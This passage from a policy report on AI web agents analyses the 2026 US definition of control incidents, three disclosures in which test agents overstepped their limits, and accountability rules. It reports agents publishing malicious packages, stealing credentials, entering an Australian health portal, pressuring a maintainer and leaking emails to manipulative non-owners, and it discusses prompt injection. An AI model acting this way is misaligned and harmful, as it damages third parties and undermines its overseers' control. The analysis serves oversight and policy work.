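The developer would need a different fix for each case. More careful reading would prevent the mix-up between hotels, and asking the user would settle the question about the tax. For the six rooms, the developer would need defences against prompt injection, and for the discount code, limits on what D may do with the calendar.

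Whether an action is within scope also depends on how narrowly one describes the permission. If D books a room for the wrong night, it has made a mistake within its scope if the permission is described as "book a room", but has acted outside its scope if the permission is described as "book a room for Tuesday".

### The October definition of a control incident

NIST, NSA and CISA defined the term "SI control incident" in their October 2026 guidance, where SI is the US government's name for AI. An event has to meet five conditions:

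- At least one SI agent acts. The agencies define these agents broadly enough to include system B, which only reads.
- The actions are significant. The guidance sets no threshold and leaves severity scores to future work.
- The actions are uninstructed, meaning that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take them.
- They compromise a policy, control or security measure, which may be explicit or implicit.
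- The operator imposed that limit to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight.

The definition covers development and testing as well as use, and it doesn't require harm to anyone outside. Investigators can apply it without establishing what the model knew or intended. A separate term, "near-miss", covers events that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If the hotel's website rejected D's discount code, that might be a near-miss.

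A footnote counts actions that result from a prompt injection or a deliberately backdoored model as instructed, so the guidance does not treat them as the "primary cause" of a control incident. Under that wording, if an injection led D to book six rooms and D then used the discount code to pay for them, which the attacker hadn't asked for, the use of the code could still qualify. A legal commentary in the National Law Review reduces the test to whether the agent itself departed from its mandate.

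The table applies the definition to the four bookings, assuming that D's user also runs it and is therefore its operator.

| What D does | Uninstructed? | Breaches the operator's limits? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books the worse of two suitable hotels | Arguable, because the user told D to choose | No | No |
| Exceeds $200 once tax is added | Arguable | Only if the limit included tax | Probably not |
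| Books six rooms because of a hostile review | No | Yes | No |
| Uses a former employer's discount code | Yes | Yes, an implicit one | Yes, if it is significant |

The most expensive of these bookings is not a control incident. Excluding it makes sense because a count of agents that depart from their instructions would be hard to interpret if it also included successful attacks. The agencies point out that an existing US definition of a cybersecurity incident concerns the system or information under threat, while the definition of a control incident concerns the AI system as the source. An injection that exposes a guest's data could fall under the older definition. But someone has to establish the cause before choosing between the two definitions, and a developer may prefer to blame an attacker.

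The definition also leaves out harm that the operator wanted, such as when a hotel's owner tells an agent to fill a rival's rooms with fake bookings. It also mentions only the operator's limits, not the user's. If a travel company ran D and the user set the $200 limit, exceeding it would count only if the company's policies, at least implicitly, required D to respect users' limits. They probably would, but the definition would be clearer if it mentioned the user.

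### Three disclosures from 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had such an event in its own laboratory. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in July in which agents based on seven models attempted a cybersecurity exercise. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking attempts. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction.

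In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it, who refused. The agent also sent messages to real people, some with harmful contents. AISI contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it and found no resulting real-world harm. It warns that several cases narrowly avoided harm, and that this depended on people being careful.

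Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2, in 1 of its 35. The other five models took none in their 44 combined runs. The runs were not independent, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. These counts therefore do not show that Mythos 5 misbehaves 21% of the time.

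AISI had permitted the internet access but not this use of it, so the event breached an implicit limit, which is enough under the US definition. In some runs, however, an error in the instructions led the agent to treat the exercise as impossible within its intended scope, and a defender of the model could argue that AISI had implicitly permitted it to go beyond that scope. AISI replies that agents also acted this way in runs where the instructions were adequate. Another complication is that some agents followed an earlier agent's messages. If that earlier agent counts as an "adversarial source", the later ones were acting on instructions and the definition excludes their actions, which is surely not what the agencies intended.

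*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's machines to retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt described the environment as a simulation and set no limits on where to look. Anthropic had also told its models that they had no internet access, but the connection was live because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that provided the test environment.

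Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had gained access to real systems, belonging to three organisations:

- Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from one company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its live data.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to go further into its systems.
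- An internal research model compromised a third company's application.

The models' written reasoning shows that they responded differently to evidence that the targets were real. In all four runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real and continued. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was still in a simulation. The internal model stopped once it recognised that its target was real. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic about the newest model's behaviour but accepts that three isolated events are not a controlled comparison.

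These events probably meet the definition of a control incident. The models would have been following instructions if their task was to attack anything within reach, but Anthropic plainly meant only the machines in the exercise. The US guidance also lists exploiting a misconfiguration "introduced by human error" as a possible control incident. If the definition applies, it would classify Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 identically, because it does not depend on what the model believes. A developer would want to treat them differently, since better information about the environment might have stopped Mythos 5, whereas Opus 4.7 continued after identifying its target as real. Anthropic considers the events closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

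The third disclosure involved ordinary research. OpenAI admits in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation in June, during internal training and evaluation. According to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), an experimental model was asked to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. When it struggled to get the figures, it took unauthorised actions that gave it access to non-public material.

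IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of OpenAI's statement, reports that the model retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics from a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and wrote files to the portal. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed any patient's records, and the portal held only aggregated data.

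This is the clearest control incident of the three. The model was supposed to use published statistics, and nobody had told it to do otherwise. The only arguable point is whether the incident was "significant". Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report that Australia considered the breach serious. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that by November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was describing it as minor.

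OpenAI identified activity at three other Australian bodies, and not all of it was clearly unauthorised. At Victoria's health department, agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve survey statistics. OpenAI considers it unclear how much access outsiders were meant to have to this information. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried and failed to get around access controls, and what they did download appears to have been public.

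A user might give system B a job like the skin-medicine task, although OpenAI's model evidently had broader tools. Several definitions exclude B because it changes nothing outside itself. But a research task doesn't limit an agent to reading if its tools allow more, and an agent with B's job and broader tools could end up writing files on somebody else's server.

### How far the tests apply to products

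AISI states that the configurations it tested are not commercially available and that there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. It does not yet know how likely such behaviour is elsewhere or how far the agents recognised that they were dealing with real people.

Anthropic goes further and says the safeguards on its products would have blocked what its models did. That is plausible for break-ins, which those safeguards are built to catch, but the company's post doesn't report a test of the claim. The models in Anthropic's runs had their safety training but lacked the classifiers and monitoring used in its products. The tests therefore show that safety training alone did not prevent these actions, but they provide much less evidence about the training and safeguards together.

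A filter for hacking may also do little about departures that don't resemble hacking. D's use of an old discount code looks like normal shopping. Let $r$ be the rate at which an agent departs from its scope on ordinary tasks, $c$ the share of departures that the product's safeguards stop, and $N$ the number of tasks. The expected number of departures that get through is

$$N \, r \, (1 - c).$$

If one task in 10,000 involved a departure and safeguards stopped 99% of departures (both made-up values), a product that performs a million tasks a day would still have one unstopped departure a day. The three disclosures don't provide $r$ or $c$. Two of them come from exercises in which the model had been told to break into something, and Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 are weak evidence about $r$ because Anthropic doesn't report how many runs had a live connection. The Australian case is the most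 relevant to web agents, since OpenAI chose the tasks to reflect questions that users might ask, but a rate can't be calculated from one case.

### Whose instructions count

So far, D has had one user, but a shared assistant may also receive messages from a user's colleagues and relatives, and from strangers. *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues' two-week study of six OpenClaw agents, examined what happens when several people can address the same agent. Each agent had an owner, who had set it up and could change its permissions. Anyone else who contacted it was a non-owner. People contacted the agents by email or the chat service Discord. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

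The agents carried out most requests from non-owners unless the requests looked openly suspicious. They listed and transferred files and ran commands for people their owners had never mentioned, even when the work had no clear purpose and did not benefit the owner. One researcher invented an urgent problem and got an agent to hand over a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. The agent then supplied the full text of nine unrelated messages.

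Whether an agent refused a request depended heavily on the wording. One refused to give a non-owner the Social Security number in an email, but when the same person asked for the whole email, it sent everything, including the number, bank account and medical details. Another treated a request to meet its owner as suspicious and declined to arrange it, but disclosed the owner's private email address in the process.

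The agent that disabled its email program to protect a confidential email was also following a non-owner's instructions. It had asked for confirmation twice, but it asked the non-owner, so the approval came from the wrong person.

These were early prototypes, and the participants were AI researchers invited to break them. The study was meant to show that certain failures can happen, for which one example is enough. It does not estimate how often agents fail. The owner of the leaked bank details was fictional. The agents also resisted some attempts, including requests to help fake the sender of an email and to tamper with data. Newer agents with narrower permissions might do better, but they would still need a way to tell who has authority over what.

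The US definition handles these cases awkwardly. The researcher who obtained the 124 emails was acting as an attacker, so the agent had instructions from an adversarial source and there was no control incident. If a confused but honest colleague had asked for the same list, the request would have come from neither the operator nor an adversary, and the disclosure could have qualified, even though the owner's loss of privacy would have been the same. The problem seldom arises in the setting the agencies mainly had in mind, a laboratory that trains or tests its own agents, because the operator usually writes the task and few other people can address the agent.

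A web agent could constantly receive requests from people other than its user or operator. A travelling companion might write to D asking for a larger room, or the hotel might ask for a copy of the guest's passport. Neither request is an attack, but D's developer has to decide who may change the booking and who may only supply information. Shapira and colleagues warn against treating a displayed identity as verified authority, so a display name isn't enough to establish who has permission.

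### Systems under test

A definition that covers only released products would exclude the model that entered the Australian portal, because OpenAI never intended to release that model. A safety policy limited to public products, as the AI Agent Index is, would also exclude the configurations that AISI tested.

The case for including systems under test in the definition is that outsiders cannot distinguish them from products. A hotel's or government agency's server receives the same requests from both, and a system under test may have fewer safeguards. An organisation that tests an agent with live internet access is operating a web agent, whether or not it has customers.

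Researchers have a serious objection to requiring product safeguards during tests. They switch safeguards off to learn what a model could do in the hands of a capable attacker, and such a rule would stop them from learning this. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so a duty to assess every run separately would also be unworkable.

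Both objections concern what the rules require more than which systems they cover. A policy could include systems under test but require different protections for them, such as a short list of permitted sites and monitoring while the test runs. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations and now intends to justify internet access each time instead of allowing it by default. Those rules could apply to a whole test environment, so nobody would have to assess each run.

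Sealed experiments could stay exempt, which would spare most small research projects. But the exemption would have to depend on what the system can actually reach. Anthropic believed its test environment was sealed, so an exemption based on the developer's belief would have covered all six runs. Under the US guidance, organisations should expect agents to find misconfigurations frequently, so someone should check the connection before the test begins.

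Written limits would also help, but they would not be enough by themselves. The guidance recommends telling agents the scope of the task and any restrictions on it, and Anthropic thinks a clearer prompt would probably have kept Claude off the internet. But the model in Australia had run into technical barriers, and Jose and Thomas quote Albanese as saying it "didn't accept no for an answer".

### Third parties who are harmed

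OpenAI defines agents by what they do "on your behalf", which covers only the user, but the people harmed in 2026 were not users. Mythos 5 obtained the credentials of a security company that was not its target. Of the three organisations in Anthropic's disclosure, the two that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything.

Third parties therefore depend on whoever ran the agent to inform them. Anthropic identified its three incidents on 24 July and began notifying the organisations on 27 July, although the earliest incident dated from April. OpenAI took much longer. According to Information Age's timeline, based on documents tabled in Australia's parliament, the breach happened on 19 June and OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August, but it did not email Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to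 an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it the next day.

The email also reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but OpenAI said publicly at the end of September that the model had retrieved some. An agency that relied on the email might have had no reason to change its passwords.

The US guidance does cover notification, which, according to the National Law Review's summary, includes telling every party whose systems an agent compromised, even those that were not the agent's final target. The practices are voluntary but, according to the commentary, likely to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed.

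The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the Australian government accepted all the recommendations of a review of the breach in November and plans to introduce a law in 2027 requiring AI companies to report such events. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a reporting law and that notification is currently at their discretion. The recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting, but it would cover misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents.

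Existing law may already protect some third parties. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician whom Jose and Thomas quote, wants governments to enforce the laws against computer intrusion before writing new ones. Head Topics reports that the OpenAI agent broke no current law. It also reports that the police had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime, so whether the agent broke the law remains unsettled.

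The main argument against adding third parties to a definition is that almost every action affects someone. When D books one hotel, another loses a customer, and nobody would call that an injury. Harm is also a feature of events rather than of the system that a definition of an agent describes. Finally, a developer can't list everyone a web agent might affect.

A narrower addition avoids most of this. A developer can record which outsiders' accounts, data and computers an agent can reach, and count access without their permission as a harm. This excludes lost customers but covers the security company and Services Australia. It would also work alongside the control-incident definition, which identifies causes. The OECD's incident monitor takes a harm-based approach, and its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) classifies the breaches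 by the unauthorised access they caused. The entry is AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official view. A category based on unauthorised access could include both hijacked agents and agents that departed from their instructions by themselves, but it would give a developer less idea of what to fix.

Some third parties would remain unprotected unless the record covers personal data that the user supplies. If a hotel's form asks for a travelling companion's date of birth, D may enter it with the full approval of its user and operator, without anyone breaking into a system or exceeding a limit. The companion never agreed to this and may not know that an agent was involved.

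## What developers test, publish and answer for

When system D books the wrong room, several companies may have contributed to the mistake. One trained the model and another wrote the scaffolding. A hotel chain built the booking tool, and a travel company combined these parts, stored the card and decided that bookings under $200 need no approval. The travel company's customer only created a calendar entry.

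### One wrong booking, four companies

Suppose the customer needs a refundable room for Friday. On Wednesday, the hotel chain's tool returns the correct terms, which allowed free cancellation until Tuesday at 6 p.m. The scaffolding condenses older steps to save space and keeps only "free cancellation". The model relies on this note and submits a payment of $189, which the travel company's software allows because it is below $200. The customer now has a nonrefundable room.

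| Company | What would have prevented the booking | What a test of its own part would probably show |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | A model that rereads the terms before paying | The model picks refundable rooms when it sees the full terms |
| Scaffolding developer | Notes that keep deadlines | The notes are short and accurate enough for most tasks |
| Hotel chain | A tool that states whether the room is refundable now | The tool returns the right terms |
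| Travel company | A rule that blocks payment once the deadline has passed | No payment exceeds $200 |

Each company could have prevented this booking, yet each could have tested its own part sensibly and found nothing wrong. The travel company was best placed to catch the problem because it chose all the parts and could have tested them together on a room whose deadline had passed. But it may not have known how the scaffolding condenses its notes.

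Staufer and colleagues found the same difficulty in real products. They describe an agent built on a business platform as a joint product of the platform and its customer, where neither fully controls or can see what the other contributes. HubSpot, for example, runs the scaffolding and automatically selects one of OpenAI's models, while its customers fill in templates and decide which actions need approval. A customer's agent could therefore get a different model without the customer changing anything. OpenAI has much more control over ChatGPT Agent, because it supplies the model and scaffolding and hosts the browser, but it has little control over the outside tools and websites the agent uses.

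When agents from different organisations deal with each other, each organisation controls even less of the outcome. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three settings: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations share a set of rules, or agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. If the hotel chain replaced its booking tool with its own agent, D might have to negotiate with a system that the travel company could neither inspect nor switch off. Reid and colleagues advise organisations that are deciding whether to deploy an agent to work out where their own controls end.

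### Why testing the model leaves the agent untested

Let $R(m, s, t, p)$ be the rate of wrong bookings for a system with model $m$, scaffolding $s$, tools $t$ and permissions $p$. A model developer that tests its model on hotel bookings measures

$$R(m, s_0, t_0, p_0),$$

where $s_0$, $t_0$ and $p_0$ are whatever it used in the laboratory. The travel company needs the rate for its own scaffolding, tools and permissions, and nothing guarantees that the two rates are close. BrowserOS, for example, went from frequent violations on SOPBench to none once researchers added SOPGuard.

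Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026), in *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, told NIST that two agents built on the same model can present radically different risks. They list ten factors that determine how secure a deployed agent is:

- what reaches the agent, through its input channels and through any memory or files it keeps
- what it can do, which depends on its permissions, its isolation from sensitive systems and whether anyone can reverse its actions
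- how easily outside content can change its plan or corrupt the data it passes between steps
- what people can see and stop, through monitoring of its reasoning, secure logs and human checkpoints

Most of these factors are up to whoever builds the scaffolding or deploys the agent. Monitoring is the main exception, since it partly depends on the model producing reasoning that people can follow. Hayum and colleagues warn that a weakness in one factor can undermine strengths in others, so checking each of the ten separately would not be enough.

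Testing every combination of model, scaffolding, tools and permissions is rarely practical. A platform that offers 3 models, 4 scaffolding versions, 10 sets of tools and 5 permission settings has 600 possible agents. Nine of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index explicitly let customers choose between models from different companies, so one product name can cover several systems.

Proving that an agent is highly reliable also takes a lot of runs. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, summarise the comments that NIST received on agent security, including an argument from Princeton researchers that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%. A hotel booking does not need the upper end of that range, but even the lower end is demanding. If D takes 40 independent steps and gets each one right 99.9% of the time, it completes the whole booking correctly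 only $0.999^{40}$, or about 96%, of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate for whole bookings is below $\varepsilon$, a tester needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{3}{\varepsilon}$$

runs without a single failure. That is about 3,000 runs for 99.9% reliability and 300,000 for 99.999%.

Testing models is still worthwhile. Almost every product in the Index runs on a GPT, Claude or Gemini model, so evaluators can concentrate on a handful of models, as Staufer and colleagues note. Improving one of these models can also benefit many products at once. But Staufer and colleagues warn that documents covering only the model may falsely reassure regulators and buyers. A bad test result is more informative than a good one. A model that misreads cancellation terms in a simple test will probably misread them inside D too, but a model that reads them perfectly can still fail if the scaffolding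 removes the deadline.

### What developers published

The Index has eight safety fields for each of its 30 products, or 240 in total. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 (56%), compared with 17% across all 45 fields for each product.

| Type of product | Safety fields with no public information | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Business agents | 69 of 104 | 66% |
| Browser agents | 24 of 40 | 60% |
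| Chat applications | 42 of 96 | 44% |

Individual products differed more. Staufer and colleagues found information on all eight fields for Anthropic's Claude Code, but on only one field for each of the products from Manus and Moonshot AI.

The developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests. The researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23 agents, and found documented third-party tests for only three: Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. They don't explain how they classified the remaining four.

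Four products had an agent-specific system card, a document in which a developer describes a system's risks and how it tested for them. These were ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (A case study in the same paper counts only two such cards, ChatGPT Agent's and Gemini's, so the criteria may not have been entirely consistent.)

A system card may also lack the information a customer needs. The large AI companies concentrate on catastrophic risks, misuse and autonomy. OpenAI tested ChatGPT Agent for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, cyber capabilities, invented facts and compliance with its usage policies, among other things. Those results would be of some use to a travel company, but they don't show how often the agent overlooks a cancellation deadline.

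Companies that sell business agents more often publish compliance certificates, which show that an outside auditor has examined how the company handles matters such as data security. HubSpot also reports a penetration test, in which a hired firm tries to break into a system, but Staufer and colleagues did not find its methods or results. Nine of the 30 agents had published results on capability benchmarks, which measure how well agents complete tasks, but often no corresponding safety results.

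Developers may have run tests that they never published, so missing information doesn't prove that they skipped a test. Few of them sent substantive comments on their entries. The researchers recorded features of the agents but not of the underlying models, so a developer that had tested its model thoroughly could still have blank fields. They may also have missed documents in languages other than English and Mandarin. The figure for browser agents covers only five products, and completing eight more fields for one of them would lower it by 20 percentage points.

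The Index also stops at the end of 2025. Outsiders have since tested more complete agents, including ChatGPT Atlas and Comet in the SOPBench runs. These tests show that outsiders can assess a company's finished product without access to the model. They mostly concern attacks, though, and an agent that resists every attack could still make other mistakes, such as booking a room after its cancellation deadline.

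### What respondents told NIST they lack

Respondents to NIST's January request for information widely agreed that agents create new security threats and that concern about these threats is holding back adoption, according to the official summary, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). They also agreed that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to publish guidance on implementation, help organisations share information and promote standards.

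Wallsten and Oh Lam, of the Technology Policy Institute, a US think tank, give more detail. They reviewed more than 80 substantive comments, which identified several gaps:

- Google asked for benchmarks designed for agents, and the Princeton researchers for standard ways to measure reliability.
- The Partnership on AI, the software company Splunk and the research centre CSET considered standards for logging and observing agents underdeveloped.
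- Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network wanted a shared database of AI vulnerabilities, like the one that already exists for ordinary software.
- Anthropic and Microsoft said that existing federal incident definitions don't fit an agent that causes harm while using access it was authorised to have.

Cybersecurity Dive reports that trade groups also asked for reference implementations (working examples that developers can copy) and for research on how to verify agents.

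These requests come from organisations that chose to respond, and some of them have products to sell. Several that want formal identities for agents promoted their own approach as the foundation for a standard. But the calls for better tests and logs came from companies, nonprofits and universities with different interests, and they match the gaps in the Index. Without a common benchmark, the travel company can't easily compare two kinds of scaffolding for D, even if both developers publish their results.

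### Who holds the evidence

A bad booking that testing misses has to be investigated, and each company may have only part of the record. The model developer might have the model's reasoning, while the scaffolding developer has the condensed note, the hotel chain has the terms its tool returned, and the travel company has the permission settings.

In May 2026, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes the gaps they identified. Conventional monitoring covers networks, devices and user accounts, so it may not detect a prompt injection or a change in a model's behaviour. Isolating one computer may not stop an agent that has access to other services. Investigators may also fail to reproduce a mistake, because the agent can act differently when they run it again. If D keeps the deadline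 in its notes on the second attempt and rejects the room, the only evidence of the mistake is what the companies recorded the first time.

The participants pointed out that model providers, cloud companies and other vendors may control the technical records and the ability to fix the problem. They recommended contracts that grant audit rights and require vendors to report incidents and preserve evidence. But a small travel company may struggle to get such terms from a large model developer.

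NIST's road map, published after the workshop, includes a revision of its main guide to incident response. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, one part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Nobody attacked D, so its booking would belong in the second part. The booking might still be too minor to include, because NIST's *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides from the workshop, describes that work as focusing especially on harm to national security and public safety.

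NIST also plans to examine what organisations should log and how they should share it, but the road map sets no deadlines. More detailed logs would help investigators, but participants noted that prompts, outputs and records of tool use can contain sensitive information. For example, a log that showed why D chose its hotel might have to include the customer's calendar.

Some evidence does not depend on the vendor. Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, argues in TechRadar that organisations should rely on logs from the systems an agent acts on and treat the agent's own account as a claim. The hotel's booking record would show when D paid and on what terms, but not why the deadline disappeared from D's notes, which the developer needs to know to prevent the next mistake.

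### How the EU AI Act reaches agents

The EU's AI Act covers AI systems but does not define "AI agent". It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates "with varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. All four hypothetical systems meet this definition, including A, which searches once and answers. The European Commission has confirmed that the Act can apply to agents, according to ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026), a law firm's note whose title calls AI agents "AI brokers" and the Act "RIA", its Spanish abbreviation.

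Most duties under the EU AI Act depend on a company's role and the system's purpose, so the Act avoids the dispute over what counts as an agent. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional activity. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that when an agent is built on another company's model, the Act regulates both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, and different companies may be responsible for each.

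If the travel company offers D under its own name, it is probably the provider, even though it trained no model and may have written little of the code. If it uses an agent that another company sells, it is a deployer. A customer who only books holidays with D is neither.

| Company | Duties while D only books hotels | Duties if it used a similar agent to screen job applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Document the model and inform companies that build on it | The same |
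| Provider of the agent | Make sure people know when they are interacting directly with AI | Also manage risks, keep technical documentation, enable logs and human oversight, and meet standards of accuracy and security |
| Deployer of the agent | Few under the Act | Follow the instructions, assign people to oversee the agent, monitor it and keep its logs |
| Supplier of a tool | Usually none for the tool alone | Agree in writing to give the provider the information and access it needs, unless the tool is free and open-source |

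Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also evaluate their models, reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. Systemic risks are large-scale harms, so these evaluations would not normally cover an agent booking the wrong hotel room.

The demanding duties in the last column apply only to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released in May, explain how to identify such systems. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, expect the draft to influence regulators even though it is not strictly binding. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk, and that human involvement does not remove that status. An agent that screened job applicants would therefore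 be in the same category whether it asked for approval, like system C, or did not, like system D.

Hotel booking isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the high-risk rules don't require D's provider to test the complete agent or publish the results. The EU has postponed these duties even for systems on the list. They now start in December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Duball, in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, attributes the delay to a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus.

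Rules based on intended purpose are hard to apply to general-purpose web agents. A company could sell an agent for browsing and shopping, and a customer could use it to sort job applications. Under the Act, a company that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties, but that company may have no access to the scaffolding or the original tests.

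The duty to inform people applies more widely. CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the duty takes effect. According to *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, an article from the industry body AAIF, the Commission's guidance uses agents as an example and places the notice at the start of the first interaction, but an agent that communicates only with machines does not have to give one. D would therefore need to identify itself as AI if it chatted with a receptionist, but apparently not if it sent a booking request to the hotel's server. The rule does little to help site operators tell which visitors are agents.

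### Singapore's approach

Singapore's voluntary framework for agentic AI puts the main responsibility on the organisation that deploys the agent, whatever the agent is for. Under the framework, that organisation should limit the risks beforehand, remain accountable for what the agent does, and make clear who is responsible for what, among its staff and between itself and its suppliers. It should also give users enough information to use the agent responsibly.

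This framework fits D better than the EU's high-risk rules do, because it applies to hotel bookings as much as to job applications. The travel company would have to decide who sets the $200 limit, who checks the logs and which supplier has to fix the notes. But if a supplier refuses to cooperate, the framework gives the travel company nothing to enforce. The EU's duty on model developers to inform companies that build on their models is narrower but legally binding.

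Neither approach gives developers a reliable way to test a finished agent. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) still lists system evaluations, and ways to verify that a system works as specified, as research topics. A companion report covers managing the risks of agents.

### Whether to require documentation for each agent

Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting has not been enough and that structured requirements may be needed. The best argument for requirements is that customers cannot judge an agent from its model, and most developers have not published the information customers would need instead. If every provider had to document its finished agents, the travel company could check how the scaffolding handles cancellation terms before giving D a card.

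Cost is a serious objection. At an illustrative $1 a run, 3,000 tests of one version of D would cost $3,000, but running the same tests on all 600 combinations on a platform would cost $1.8 million. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, told NIST that overly prescriptive or blanket rules could hold back useful agents without meaningfully improving security. Wallsten and Oh Lam say compliance costs fall harder on small companies, but they found that only one respondent, an association of app developers, raised the issue directly.

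A testing requirement could be much cheaper to meet if developers had to test only a product's standard configuration and tell customers which changes would make the results unreliable. Customers would then have to test their own changes. This approach would sometimes miss a bad combination of settings, but testing every combination is unrealistic, and many agents currently come with no published results.

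Keeping the rules voluntary might not save small developers much money either. Wallsten and Oh Lam point out that courts can use a published NIST standard to judge whether a company was negligent, and that insurers and government buyers can require companies to meet it. They also worry that a standard can favour the company whose design it adopts. That concern is a stronger argument against prescribing a particular identity system than against requiring developers to describe what they built and how they tested it.

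A detailed account of an unfixed weakness could help attackers, and developers have legitimate trade secrets. These are better reasons to limit what developers publish than to exempt them from keeping documentation. The AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, which providers keep available for regulators instead of publishing. Agent developers could similarly give regulators the detailed attack results and give customers the tested configuration, the main failure rates and the limits of the tests. Outside auditors could check the confidential material. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the US agencies' voluntary guidance on control incidents already recommends independent auditors.

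Agents also change quickly, so a report on D could be out of date as soon as the scaffolding developer releases an update or the platform switches to another model. An old report can be worse than none if customers assume it still applies. A provider could reduce this risk by dating the results, listing the exact versions tested, and repeating a smaller set of tests after each significant change. This would work for HubSpot's customers only if the platform told them when it changed the model.

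Companies could also satisfy the rule with documents as uninformative as HubSpot's mention of its penetration test. A useful rule would have to require companies to disclose their results and methods, and someone would have to check them.

On balance, mandatory documentation seems justified for agents that can spend money or use people's accounts, if it is short and covers the finished agent. The provider should normally write it, because the provider decides how the parts fit together. In D's case, the provider is the travel company, which would need information from the scaffolding developer to write it properly. If the scaffolding is a free open-source project, there may be nobody obliged to supply that information, and the travel company itself would have to inspect the code and test how it handles deadlines.
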